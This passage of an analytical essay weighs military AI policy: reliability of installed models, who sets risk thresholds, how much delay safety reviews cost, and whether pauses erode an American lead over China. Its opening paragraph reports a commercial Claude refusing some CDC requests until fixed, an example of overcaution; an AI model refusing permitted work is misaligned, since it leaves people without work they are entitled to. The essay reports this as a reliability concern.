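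The two courts' conclusions about reliability conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, as Lin found, but a model can still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Thorough testing is the best way to discover such refusals before a battle, and testing is one of the areas where Hegseth wanted fewer barriers.

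### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that people may accept without having to act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organizations are using a supposed arms race with China to weaken these thresholds for military AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had helped develop the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, with a much lower target for new designs. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that competition did not require the United States to abandon strict safety standards. They also warn that unreliable AI could weaken the country against China, because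 enemies would exploit the AI's flaws.

The precedent suits power stations better than weapons, because delaying a power station mainly costs money, while delaying a weapon during a war can lead to deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for AI, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to look beyond average error rates, but a commander still has to choose between the machine and a person. If a tired crew misidentifies five aircraft in 1,000 and the software misidentifies two, the crew is the safer choice only if it has some other advantage.

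Their argument does not clearly favor either side in the Anthropic dispute. They want democratic institutions to set risk thresholds and technologists only to measure the risks. This counts against letting a company decide which military uses are too dangerous, even when it is stricter than the government, and against letting a defense secretary decide by memo that imperfect alignment is acceptable. Congress would be a better place to settle the question.

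### How much time does a constraint cost?

Even a real Chinese lead would justify removing a constraint only if the constraint causes enough delay to affect the military balance and the benefit of saving that time outweighs the harm from the failures that follow.

Ruzic argues for developing weapons faster. The "constraint" in the article's title means scarcity and the pressure of combat, not safety rules. Under sanctions, Russia kept improving its Lancet attack drone, which costs $30,000 to $35,000, by fixing problems within weeks and accepting less reliable weapons. Ruzic writes that Western programs take five to ten years while adversaries adapt in six to 18 months, and predicts that the United States will lose future wars for this reason.

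This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets entire new weapons programs against improvements to existing weapons. Ruzic also acknowledges inferring China's methods from outward signs because its institutions are opaque, and such signs are weak evidence for predicting defeat. The article does not call for abolishing oversight. It proposes, among other things, ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours instead of six months.

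How much that would help depends on what the board reviews. In a seven-year program, cutting a six-month review to 72 hours saves about 7 percent of the time. For a new AI model that is otherwise ready to install, the review might be nearly the whole delay. A six-month review would leave American units using models about six months old, which would cancel most of the American lead if Chinese units received the newest Chinese models at once.

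Delay can also kill people. Michael asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Suppose that drones kill ten soldiers a month and that the laser would save six of them. If the army spent three more months testing it, 18 soldiers would die whom the laser would have saved. If there is a 20 percent chance that the testing would find and fix a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, it would save ten lives on average, so the army should field the laser now. If the fault would instead bring down an airliner with 200 people aboard, testing would save 40 lives on average, so the army should wait. It might do even better to use the laser now where airliners do not fly and test it further before using it elsewhere.

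A slow program might also weaken deterrence, if Chinese leaders thought they could win a war before new American weapons arrived. But a weapon deters best when both sides believe it works. The Army fielded Dark Eagle about three years late, partly because its tests kept failing. If the Army had fielded it on time, the missile would not yet have flown successfully from launch to target.

### Calls for a slowdown

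Slowing all AI development would be a much larger constraint than any single test. In September 2026 the Pentagon refused to slow down. Trump was more flexible in November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

Taken literally, this would allow guardrails that shorten the American lead. If Chinese models are seven months behind and China does not slow down, a three-month American pause would still leave a lead of four months. A pause of that length every year would erase the lead in less than two and a half years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies train partly on the answers of American models and would have fewer new models to copy.

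Nobody can measure which military uses AI better, so it is hard to decide what "far behind" means. An official who dislikes a guardrail can always say it would cause too much delay. To apply Trump's condition fairly, the government would have to estimate how many months each guardrail would add, then check the estimate against the actual delay. If China slowed down as well, the condition would allow much stricter guardrails, but each government would need a way to confirm that the other was keeping its word.
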